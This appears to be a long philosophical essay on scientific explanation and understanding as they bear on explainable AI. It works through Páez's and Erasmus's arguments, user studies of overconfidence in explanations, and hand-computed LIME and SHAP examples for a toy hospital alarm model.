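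Mechanists disagree about how much detail this requires. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of how a nerve cell fires included channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but not the molecules that open and close them. Carl Craver therefore calls it a sketch of a mechanism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens offers a principle for doing so. To explain why a window broke, he would start with all the physical influences on it and remove those that affected only how it broke. By that standard, an explanation of the alarm needs the table and the threshold, but not the make of the loudspeaker.

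### Asking what would have changed

According to James Woodward, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is like a well-run experiment that affects the outcome only through the thing it manipulates. On his account, an explanation needs the facts of the case and a general rule connecting causes to effects. Together, these must imply the event and let us answer what-if questions about it.

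The rule does not have to be a law of nature. Hooke's law, that the force in a spring grows in proportion to its stretch, fails once the spring breaks. Woodward thinks it can still explain, because it holds over some range of interventions. The ward's table also qualifies, because a reader can use it to answer what-if questions about both lactate and age.

This handles Hempel's problem cases. Jones would not have become pregnant even without the pills, so they are irrelevant. Moving the patient away from the window would not silence the alarm, but entering a lower age in the record would. Unplugging the alarm would not make the patient younger. Interventions also distinguish the output from the illness, since changing the lactate figure in the record can silence the alarm but leaves the patient just as ill.

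One criticism of Woodward's standard is that it favours too much detail. A full description of the ward computer's circuits would answer more what-if questions than the table does, such as what would happen if a particular wire broke. If answering more questions makes an explanation better, the circuit description should be a better explanation than the table, but few doctors would agree. There is also a dispute about which interventions count as possible. We can easily change the age in a record, but it's less clear what it would mean to change the patient's actual age.

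### Answering a particular question

Van Fraassen (1980) put the listener's question at the centre, writing that an explanation "is an answer to a why-question". Such a question usually has an unspoken contrast. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the example of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" may be a good answer or a useless one, depending on which contrast the questioner had in mind.

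The same applies to the alarm. Suppose the patient in the next bed also has high lactate but is 60. If a doctor asks why the alarm sounded for our patient and not for the neighbour, the answer is that our patient is over 75. If the doctor asks why it sounded tonight and not this morning, the answer must be that the lactate has risen, because our patient was already over 75 this morning. Both questions are about the same alarm, but a doctor who received the answer to the wrong one would learn nothing useful.

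Context also determines what kind of connection the questioner wants, such as a cause or a purpose. Van Fraassen illustrated this with a variant of the flagpole example, in which an owner built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would be a certain length. He suggested that in this case the shadow does explain the height. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that the explanation is the owner's desire for such a shadow, a desire that came before the tower.

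They also objected more broadly that if context can supply any kind of connection, someone who believes in astrology can "explain" a death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen could answer that a scientific explanation may use only the kinds of connection that scientists currently accept. This excludes astrology, but it mostly leaves scientists to tell good explanations from bad, and it helps little when they disagree about whether a theory explains something.

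Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this everyday kind of explanation the relevant one for AI. They argue that people who ask about an automated decision want to know how a particular model works or why it behaved as it did in one case, rather than to learn general scientific laws.

### Contrasts and what-if statements

The AI literature often uses "contrastive explanation" for answers about how to get a different outcome. Mittelstadt and colleagues, for example, describe the question "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?" as part of a search for contrastive explanations. Páez objects that contrastive explanations and answers to such questions are "two very different things". A contrastive explanation must give a factual answer to "Why this rather than that?", whereas a statement of what would have brought about the other outcome is hypothetical, and he does not count it as an explanation.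 He also notes that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) proposed calling the usual what-if methods contrastive rather than counterfactual.

"Our patient is over 75 and the neighbour is not" states facts about two real patients and explains why only one alarm sounded. "With normal lactate, the alarm would have stayed silent" is also true, and it helps a doctor who doubts the blood sample, but it does not explain the contrast, because both patients have high lactate.

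What-if statements are still a good way to test a contrastive explanation. Our patient and the neighbour also have different names and beds. To find out which difference matters, we can ask whether the alarm would have sounded if our patient had had the neighbour's name, or the neighbour's age. Only the change of age would have prevented the alarm. Páez is right that a single what-if statement is not a contrastive explanation, but we may need several of them to know whether we have such an explanation.

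Páez also objects that the standard what-if methods show how to change an output but not why it changes. Many of them alter one input while holding all the others fixed, as if the inputs did not affect one another. This assumption is harmless when we are explaining the model's output, because we can enter any combination of lactate and age into the ward's model. But advice about what to do for the patient can be badly wrong if it relies on the assumption, since a treatment that lowers lactate will probably change other things too.

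Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, similarly concludes that the explanations several popular methods give are incomplete rather than false. What-if methods correctly identify small changes that would alter an output, and heatmaps correctly represent part of what the model does. But a heatmap that highlights a shovel does not show whether the model responded to the shovel's colour, its shape or some combination.

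### The case that neural networks are explainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think AI researchers have been recreating accounts of explanation that already exist. They argue that both of Hempel's models, Salmon's causal processes and the mechanists' account apply to neural networks as they do to any other phenomenon. They were responding in part to Páez's 2019 claim that traditional explanations of opaque models are impossible.

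Their main argument is that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. Suppose a steel ball moves across a table when someone brings a magnet close. We can explain the movement by the law that magnets attract iron and steel. We can also replace that law with several detailed laws about magnetic force and motion, and add measurements of the distance and the friction. The new explanation is much harder to follow, but the movement still follows deductively from true premises that include laws. They say the same of mechanisms: "Complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less." Statistical explanations are slightly different, because a new fact can lower the probability of the event. Erasmus and colleagues accept that this makes the explanation worse, but they maintain that it is still an explanation.

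Erasmus and colleagues apply the argument to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. When a hospital used it, its category matched the experts' 90% of the time. To explain one classification in Hempel's way, Erasmus and colleagues would list the network's structure, all its weights (the numbers set in training) and the image's numerical values. From these they would derive the output, and then apply the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable category. Using Hempel's statistical model, they would explain the network's accuracy by its training. For the causal and mechanistic explanations, they would describe how signals pass between the network's nodes.

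A more accurate model therefore does not have to be less explainable. Any trade-off would be between accuracy and how easily people can understand the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues admit that their view counts many bad and unsatisfying explanations as explanations. They leave out van Fraassen's and Woodward's accounts because they do not think explainability should depend on how deep or satisfying anyone finds the result.

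Erasmus and colleagues also choose not to use an easier argument, that every network has an explanation just by existing. This would follow if explanations were things in the world rather than descriptions of them, as some philosophers hold. But Erasmus and colleagues reply that people who call for explainable AI want a description that someone can give.

### Páez's reply

Páez responds that the claim that every output has an explanation is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown. If an explanation is instead a true description of what produced the output, the claim is false, because we cannot always provide one. He then examines each of the four accounts.

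His objection to the statistical explanation succeeds. Hempel wanted to explain individual events, whereas Erasmus and colleagues explain an accuracy rate. If we apply their version to a single output, we learn only that a reliable cat detector will probably recognise a cat, which is already implied by calling it reliable.

Páez is also right that the causal explanation relies on an analogy. The "signals" between a network's nodes are numbers, and numbers cannot carry a physical mark such as a scuff. Real causal processes do take place in the computer's circuits, but Páez says there would be no way to match these to the network's mathematical operations. That is hard to accept, since engineers design processors so that particular electrical states represent particular numbers. He also cites Juan Durán's point that each run of a program may use different physical components, so a record of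 the circuits would explain only one run. But one run is all we need to explain one alarm. Explanations also may not have to be causal. Hempel allowed for non-causal ones, and Kasirzadeh counts mathematical facts about how an algorithm learns as part of what explains its outputs.

Páez objects to the derivation from weights because, he argues, a trained network contains no laws. Hempel said that a finite list of particular facts is not a law, and a network's weights are such a list. Yet earlier in the same chapter Páez calls machine-learning models "akin to a law of nature", because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Both descriptions are partly right, since the weights are particular facts about one artefact but together define a rule that gives an output for any image. Hempel would probably not have called this rule a law, which is a problem for using his model. The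 network may still be explainable, because biologists and economists also explain things with rules that have exceptions or a narrow scope. Woodward requires only a rule that holds under some interventions, and a trained network's rule holds for any change we make to its input.

### Are true explanations out of reach?

Páez's boldest claim, made in 2019, is that it is impossible in principle to give a true explanation of why a black-box model made a particular decision. He has defended this on the grounds that neural networks involve randomness, that their inner layers are inaccessible, and that it is hard to establish which weights they use.

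A tiny network that reproduces the ward alarm can help test these reasons. Let *x* be 1 if the patient's lactate is high and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 if the patient is over 75 and 0 otherwise. The network has one hidden unit, *h* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which is 1 when *x* and *y* are both 1 and 0 otherwise. The risk, in percent, is 10 + 20*x* + 10*y* + 20*h*. For our patient, *x*, *y* and *h* are all 1, so the risk is 10 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 60. This is above the threshold of 35, so the alarm sounds.

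Randomness does not prevent this derivation. Chance often affects training, and it might explain why a weight ended up as 20 instead of 19. But once training is over, the weights are fixed numbers. Páez now says that a trained model "does not behave stochastically", which undercuts his 2019 argument from randomness. Some systems make random choices as they run, as chatbots usually do when they choose words. To derive one of their outputs, we would also need a record of those choices. Without it, we could derive only how probable the output was.

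The argument about which weights a network uses relies on the mathematical result that different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, so even unlimited data may not reveal which set a model has. In our tiny network, we could change the hidden unit to max(0, 2*x* + 2*y* − 2) and its weight in the final sum from 20 to 10, and every patient would get the same risk as before. A nurse could watch the alarm for years without learning which version the hospital had installed, but the manufacturer could find out by opening the file. The result limits what we can infer from a model's behaviour but doesn't stop us from reading its weights directly.

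Anyone who has the model file can also inspect the inner layers. The computer needs the weights to calculate an output, so a developer can print any of them, along with the value of every hidden unit for a given patient. Outsiders often can't do this for commercial reasons, as with COMPAS, but disclosure would remove that obstacle.

A true derivation of the output usually exists, and someone can usually produce it. Páez's dilemma leaves out this possibility. The claim that the derivation exists is not trivial, because the derivation is a description, and it satisfies factivity because it is true. A network with the mammogram system's design has about 11 million weights, and nobody could follow the whole calculation. Páez accepts that a true description of the model exists, but calls it "forever inaccessible to human subjects". But people can inspect the description even if they cannot take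 it in.

His remaining argument is that a neural network's weights are hard to interpret. The effect of one input can depend on all the others, so it is hard to say what any input contributes. Even in the tiny network, high lactate adds 20 points to a younger patient's risk and 40 to an older patient's. We can state that whole pattern in a sentence because there are only two inputs. We may not be able to do the same for the thousands of pixels in a mammogram, but the derivation would still be true.

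However, truth alone does not make the derivation a good explanation. For a patient with high lactate who is under 75, the hidden unit is 0, so its weight could be 500 instead of 20 and the risk would still be 30%. A complete list of a large network's weights may include many that made no difference to a particular output, without showing which ones. The birth-control pills example has the same problem. Erasmus and colleagues say that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in that way. They may be right about the network as a whole, but a weight that matters for one patient can be irrelevant for another.

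An explanation does not have to be complete to be true, either. "With normal lactate, the alarm would have stayed silent" is short, true and easy to check. On Strevens's approach, an explanation could omit most of the calculation and stay true, provided the omitted parts made no difference. Buijsman agrees that current tools do not truly explain black-box models, but says this is not enough reason to think no tool ever will.

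Páez's claim holds only as a point about what people can follow. For many decisions by large networks, nobody has an account that is true, includes everything that made a difference and is short enough for a person to use. Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" in AI and aim for understanding, which he thinks does not always depend on truth. But the difficulty of finding such an account varies from model to model. For the classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, "there is snow in the picture" came close, but there may be no equivalent sentence for the mammogram network.

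## What it takes to understand a decision

Páez wants the field to aim for understanding, so he has to say what understanding is. He begins by distinguishing it from knowing the right answer to a why-question. Someone may have often heard in serious news reports that greenhouse gases are largely responsible for global warming, without ever thinking about how they warm the planet. In Páez's view, this person knows why the planet is warming but doesn't understand why. They can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

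The doctor on our ward was in the same position. The message "Alarm raised: high lactate, age over 75" gave the true reason for the alarm, but not enough information to work out whether a normal lactate reading would have prevented the alarm.

Philosophers disagree about how deep this difference goes. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, treats it as a matter of degree. Wei gives the example of a child who learns from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't explain how wiring starts one. In Wei's system, knowing why is the lowest level of understanding, and the next level, everyday understanding, also requires some grasp of why the explanation explains. The standard also depends on the setting. A child in a classroom may get credit for saying that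 the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit, but an undergraduate in an astrophysics seminar would need to say more.

### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding-why is about a single outcome, such as why the alarm went off tonight. Understanding a system, which philosophers call objectual understanding, means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Functional understanding means knowing what a system is for and which inputs go with which outputs, without knowing how it works.

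Páez takes the third kind of understanding from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who contrast it with understanding a mechanism. An alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her at a certain time, and also because a circuit has connected its buzzer to a power source. Most owners understand the first reason but know little about the circuit.

A nurse on our ward has functional understanding if she knows that the alarm is meant to warn of patients who may soon deteriorate, and that it sounds for patients over 75 with high lactate. Someone who understands the system also knows that the model estimates a patient's risk from age and lactate, and that the alarm compares this risk with a threshold of 35%. If the hospital considered lowering the threshold to 25%, this person, unlike the nurse, could predict that the alarm would also sound for younger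 patients with high lactate, whose risk is 30%.

According to the research Páez cites, people often favour functional reasoning and find it less demanding. Functional reasoning also makes it easy to conclude that similar inputs will produce similar outputs. But he thinks aiming only for functional understanding amounts to trusting the model like an oracle. One of his reasons is that a pattern in past data may not hold in future data. If the hospital changed how it measures lactate, for example, the alarm's past record would be a poor guide to its performance. Another is that past accuracy does not help anyone work out who is to blame when a decision does unexpected harm.

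### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers often say that a person who understands something "grasps" it, and critics from Hempel onwards have dismissed this as a subjective feeling. Petri Ylikoski, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Henk de Regt avoid the problem by treating understanding as an ability. Páez reports that, for Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, people understand something if they can say what would have happened had things been different, what would happen if something changed, and how to bring about a change they want. De Regt describes understanding as skill in using what one knows. One example, from the introduction to his interview on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 225 Henk De Regt*), is working out roughly what a theory predicts without doing the calculations. Páez also cites Wilkenfeld for the view that understanding requires what-if thinking.

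Páez adds that people can show understanding by repairing a system, improving it, profiting from it or gaming it. The lender who fears that applicants will game a credit score is therefore worried about applicants who understand it well. What counts as understanding can also change over time. Seventeenth-century scholars generally found mechanics intelligible only if bodies moved each other by contact, but later scholars accepted action at a distance after Newton's theory of gravity succeeded.

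People can have an ability that they can't put into words. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the computer scientist Zachary Lipton) pointed out that people can learn causes from images and physical models. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards without being able to explain it.

In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), Strevens rejects this possibility for science, holding that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa similarly claims that an account of how we know explanations can capture everything of philosophical interest about scientific understanding. Neither view reduces understanding to memorising. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), Strevens says that a person must grasp a correct explanation, not merely possess it,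 and that grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it. A doctor who reads "high lactate" but couldn't tell a high reading from a normal one would not have grasped the explanation of the alarm.

The two camps are closer than they first appear. Boge notes in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that de Regt separates understanding a theory, which is the ability to use it, from understanding a phenomenon, which requires an adequate explanation based on that theory. Strevens likewise says that people understand with a theory when they can use it to explain a range of things. The camps still disagree about whether someone like the orrery's viewer understands without an explanation or has grasped an explanation that they cannot put into words.

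Short, true statements about what changed an output are often available, even for a large network. Both sides of this dispute can accept that a person who has such a statement and can use it understands at least something about the decision. The dispute would matter a great deal for AI if Páez were right that black-box models have no true explanations, because on Strevens's view nobody could then understand their decisions.

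### How much has to be true

Duncan Pritchard argues for factivity with a simple example. If I believe that vandals burned down my house, when the cause was faulty wiring, I clearly do not understand why it burned down. Most philosophers accept factivity for understanding why something happened, but many are more lenient about understanding a whole system or subject.

Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, argues that scientific understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs, because scientists understand their subjects through models, idealisations and distortions. In earlier work she called a model "true enough" if it is approximately true, or if it departs from the truth only in ways or cases that do not matter for the purpose. Páez's example is an underground railway map, which distorts the distances between stations to make it easier to read but still has to show the right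 lines, stations and intersections. A passenger could use it to change trains but not to estimate how long it would take to walk between stations.

Páez goes further and argues that even understanding why something happened doesn't always require truth. His example is an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but few people would conclude that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Páez concludes that the truth requirement, known as factivity, is defensible only in simple cases, and that machine learning is not one of them.

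The bridge example does not support such a strong conclusion. Newtonian physics is extremely accurate for objects as large and slow as bridges. The engineer can use it to reach true conclusions, such as that a cable snapped under too much weight and that a thicker one would have held. The homeowner's story fails on this point, because the house would have burned down even without vandals. An engineer who used the same physics but blamed the wrong cable would understand no more than the homeowner does. So the example fits the moderate view, which Páez also describes, that only the central claims have to be true.

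Ability theorists also disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require correct answers to what-if questions, while de Regt asks only that the theory be intelligible and that the answers be consistent and fit the evidence. Páez sides with de Regt, partly because many what-if statements are impossible to check. This is a fair point about the climate, since we can't stop all human activity and measure what happens. But it is a weak reason to relax the standard for AI, because anyone with access to a trained model can change an input, run the model again and see whether the answer was right.

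Elgin's test also shows that a false claim can be useful for one question and harmful for another. Consider the rule "the alarm sounds whenever lactate is high". It correctly implies that our patient's alarm would have stayed silent with normal lactate, so it is true enough for a doctor who doubts the blood sample. But it also implies that the alarm would have sounded if the patient had been 60, which is false. *Explicating objectual understanding* allows for such cases by making understanding depend on how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how justified the person is in relying on it, all of which come in degrees. A doctor could use the lactate rule very skillfully and still understand the alarm poorly.

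### From one decision to the whole model

Páez's positive argument is that nobody can understand a model's decision without understanding something about the model. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who understands why a model made a decision can answer what-if questions about that decision.
2. Real what-if reasoning requires theoretical knowledge of how the model works. Changing the inputs and watching the outputs does not provide it.
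3. To know how the model works is, at least to some degree, to understand the model as a system.
4. Therefore, understanding why a model made a decision requires some understanding of the model as a system.

He also draws on Grimm's *Understanding* (2009) to argue that understanding why is understanding one part of a system, not a separate kind of understanding. For instance, someone who can answer questions about volcanoes and global temperature must already know something about the atmosphere.

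The second step is the weakest. Páez says that people who change inputs and watch outputs can only form generalisations "with a very weak inductive base". Yet earlier in the paper he describes this kind of experimenting as a way to begin understanding a system and an obvious source of causal knowledge. He also treats the ability to manipulate a system into a desired state as a sign of understanding. We could reconcile the two passages by saying that people gain knowledge by experimenting and later reason with it, but then someone who has experimented enough can reason about what would have happened, and the second step is false as it stands.

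A single trial doesn't even require a generalisation. If a doctor enters normal lactate for our patient and the model returns 20%, the doctor knows the model would have given 20% had the lactate been normal. The doctor has to generalise only about inputs that nobody has tried. The ward's model has four possible combinations of signs, so four trials would show its output for every possible input.

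People who run fewer trials can draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who tests the effect of lactate only on younger patients may conclude that it always adds 20 points, and expect our patient's risk to be 40% instead of 60%. This problem is much worse with larger models. A loan model with five yes-or-no inputs, one input with three possible values and one with four can receive 384 different applications. Twenty yes-or-no inputs would allow more than a million.

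So Páez is right that a few trials are often a poor basis for reasoning. People need a correct generalisation about how the inputs combine, whether they reach it through theory or experiment. Some evidence supports this. Páez cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which some people saw only what-if statements about a system's advice. They were no better than people given no explanation at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, or at predicting advice in new situations. Explanations in the form of rules helped people identify the factor but not predict new advice. Buijsman concluded from such results that a what-if statement helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation.

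*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of what-if statement. On our ward, a "point" statement might say that the alarm would have stayed silent if the patient had been 60, while an "interval" statement might say that it would have stayed silent at any age up to 75. Only interval statements significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. We would expect this result if people need help generalising, but it doesn't prove that intervals are better than points, because one format can reach significance while the other narrowly misses it.

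In his later chapter, Páez gives another reason for the second step. He says that real what-if statements need a space of possibilities, which only laws and background conditions or a full causal model can define. This is true of questions about the patient's health, but for questions about the output, the trained model already defines the space, because it assigns an output to every input it can receive.

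The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that to understand a decision a person must grasp how the inputs jointly determine the output, at least in similar cases, but need not know about the model's inner parts. A nurse could answer any question about a different patient without knowing which of the tiny network's two equivalent sets of weights the hospital had installed. She would have a thorough functional understanding of the model. Páez considers functional understanding too limited, and it is for anyone who has to decide whether to change the threshold or find out why the model has started to fail, but a doctor at the bedside can often manage with it.

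### Testing whether someone understands

If understanding is an ability, researchers can test it. Ylikoski argues that we judge whether people understand something by how they perform, without having to guess what is in their heads. One such test is forward simulation, in which people see a case, often with an explanation, and predict the model's output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) pairs this with counterfactual simulation, in which people change one input to get a different output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes another version, in which people see a case with its output and explanation, and predict the output for an altered case. On the ward, we might ask a nurse whether the alarm will sound for a 60-year-old with high lactate, or what would have kept it from sounding for our patient.

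A nurse who believes the alarm sounds whenever lactate is high will predict the alarm perfectly on any ward that has no younger patients with high lactate, so a fair test has to include such a patient. Experienced doctors might also predict the alarm well just by judging how ill each patient looks. That would show that they understand illness, and perhaps that the model is accurate, but not that they understand the model.

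Experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers now have language models make the predictions instead, which can cause a similar problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the models can predict without using the explanations. A good score may then be weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

It is much easier to ask people how well they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), end users rated their understanding of an AI system and their trust in it after seeing charts of its decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. Both ratings were significantly higher with the explanations, and a statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the system more partly because they felt they understood it better. If people can be wrong about how well they understand, the trust that comes from feeling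 they do may be misplaced.

### When people overrate their understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that the feeling of understanding is often mistaken. They asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then had them write explanations and answer questions. People consistently lowered their ratings afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One proposed cause is that people who can name a system's main parts mistake this for knowing how the parts work. Another is that people rarely have to explain complex things, so they seldom discover what they don't know.

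Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the experiment to explainable AI. They asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform, where a model estimated each borrower's risk of default. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven inputs, which allowed 384 different applications. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red or blue shading to show SHAP feature attributions. They could call up more requests, or invent an applicant and see how the predicted risk changed as they edited the details.

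A group of 107 people took part online without supervision. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points.

| Stage | Average self-rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.64 |

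Most stayed confident until they saw their results. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight prediction questions correctly, and guessing would have got about 1.9 right. Their final rating was lower than the one they had given before seeing any explanation. Another 40 people took part with a moderator present and spent more time on each task. Their average rating fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to write down how the model worked, but they still answered only 2.85 questions correctly on average.

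The results also bear on Páez's doubts about experimenting with inputs. These participants could experiment freely, but the online group explored for less than four minutes on average. Six people who thought aloud all noticed that the inputs affected one another, but they often misjudged how much. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that gender mattered too. The experiment shows that people thought they had learned more from the attributions than they had. It doesn't show that the attributions were useless, because Chromik and colleagues did not test how well people could predict the model without explanations.

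Satisfaction with an explanation can also be misleading. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people had to choose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. Some received useful explanations, some received empty ones that only looked like explanations, and some received none. People found the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying, but only those who received the useful ones did better on tests of what they had learned.

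People may also use a true explanation to answer a question that it does not address. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines such mistakes through interviews about an applicant, Alex. Participants saw explanations of Alex's score and had to say, among other things, what he could change to get a score of 50 and what score a second applicant would receive. They could then question a chatbot about the model. The chatbot gave them more explanations but did not tell them when an earlier conclusion had lacked support. A doctor could make the same mistake with our patient's attributions. Lactate ranks first, so the doctor might expect the alarm to sound for the neighbour, who has high lactate but is only 60.

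In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent comparison of self-ratings and predictions. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The AI looked for a peak or a valley in one short stretch of each curve, which was hard to find because there were similar bumps elsewhere. A heatmap showed people where to look. It matched the correct stretch exactly for one group and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. After 20 practice curves with feedback, each person predicted the AI's answers for 20 new curves. Participants could not rely on background knowledge, as a doctor might.

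| Heatmap in the right place | Average prediction accuracy | People who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right, yet well over a third of people felt they understood. On average across the groups, no self-rating correlated above 0.24 with prediction accuracy. The correlations were somewhat higher, at 0.28 to 0.43, when the heatmaps were exactly right, and mostly close to zero otherwise. Self-ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were faulty and people most needed a warning.

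Successful prediction did not guarantee understanding either. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves. Someone guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time, so luck can't explain many of these scores. But when Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 named peaks or valleys. Nine named something else, and two said they found no pattern.

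The nine may have understood the AI without being able to put it into words, like the viewer of the orrery. Or they may have learned a trick for reading the heatmaps without learning what the AI was doing. We can't tell which is true from a single written question. Removing the heatmap for some of the curves might help, since a trick that depends on it would stop working, but in this experiment the peaks and valleys were hard to find without it. Researchers could also change a curve in a way that would alter the decision under the person's stated rule but not under the AI's, then ask the person what the AI would do. Someone who understood the AI but described it badly would predict the same decision as before.

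## Whether a simplified copy of a model can explain it

People shown faulty heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment could not easily spot the faults. Users of real explanation tools are usually in the same position. LIME and SHAP both describe a complicated model as a simple sum, in which each input adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. The ward alarm is small enough that we can work out both explanations by hand and compare them with the model.

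### How LIME fits a stand-in

Suppose the hospital can run the alarm's model but cannot see its table. LIME builds a stand-in around one patient in four steps.

1. Describe the case as a list of items that a person can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues use words for texts and patches of similar pixels for photographs. For our patient, the items are the two warning signs.
2. Make variants of the case by removing some of the items, and run the model on each variant.
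3. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the more the variant differs from the original case.
4. Find the linear model that best matches the original model's outputs, with errors on heavily weighted variants counting most. A linear model starts from a fixed number and adds a fixed number of points for each item present.

In symbols, the explanation of a case is the stand-in *g* that minimises

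*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

Here *f* is the original model, the sum runs over the variants *z*, and π(*z*) is the weight of each variant. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues do by limiting the number of items in the stand-in. They set each variant's weight to exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

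For our patient, we use each of the four combinations once and halve its weight for each sign we remove. The best-fitting stand-in starts at 1.1% and adds 33.3 percentage points for high lactate and 23.3 for age over 75 (all rounded).

| Signs present | Weight | Model's risk | Stand-in's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 60% | 57.8% |
| High lactate alone | 1/2 | 30% | 34.4% |
| Age over 75 alone | 1/2 | 20% | 24.4% |
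| Neither | 1/4 | 10% | 1.1% |

The simplified copy is most accurate for our patient and least accurate for a patient with neither sign. It puts every patient on the correct side of the 35% threshold, but only narrowly for a patient with high lactate alone.

But the scores depend on choices that the model does not determine. If all four combinations counted equally, lactate would get 30 points and age 20. If the weights of the altered cases shrank towards zero, the scores would approach 40 and 30, and the stand-in would give a patient with neither sign an impossible risk of about −10%. If we kept the original weights but allowed only one item, the stand-in would use lactate and give everyone with high lactate a risk of 50%, including the 60-year-old in the next bed, whose alarm is silent. Babic and Cohen (2023) point out in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that mathematics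 cannot uniquely determine how to measure either complexity or closeness.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A list of image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint is not in any one patch. If a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear approximation. They suggest estimating how faithful the approximation is on the variants and showing the result to the user.

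The method can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages they had kept back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figure would have had no reason to suspect this.

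### How Shapley values divide up an output

SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the method with two people who share a $20 ride. If Alice, who has the better customer rating, books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Alice's Shapley value is the average of what she adds to the cost in the two orders, (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50. Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50.

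To explain a model, we replace the passengers with inputs and the fare with the output. If there are *n* inputs, there are *n*! possible orders, and the score of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all the orders. *S* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when those inputs have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. For the alarm, let the baseline be a patient with neither sign, whose risk is 10%.

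| Order | Points lactate adds | Points age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 30 (from 30% to 60%) |
| Age first, then lactate | 40 (from 20% to 60%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The scores add up exactly, since 10 + 30 + 20 = 60. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the alarm would have sounded if the patient had been 60. The doctor subtracts the 20 points for age, gets 40%, and expects an alarm. In fact the model gives 30%, so the alarm would not have sounded. The doctor's arithmetic is correct, but age never adds 20 points in this model. It adds 10 points to the risk of a patient with normal lactate and 30 to the risk of a patient with high lactate.

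No other pair of fixed scores would solve the problem. Removing age lowers our patient's risk by 30 points and removing lactate lowers it by 40, but removing both lowers it by only 50. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an everyday example of the same problem. Someone who thinks an animal is a bee might accept that it is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether to say that their belief that it is a bee depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or weakly on both.

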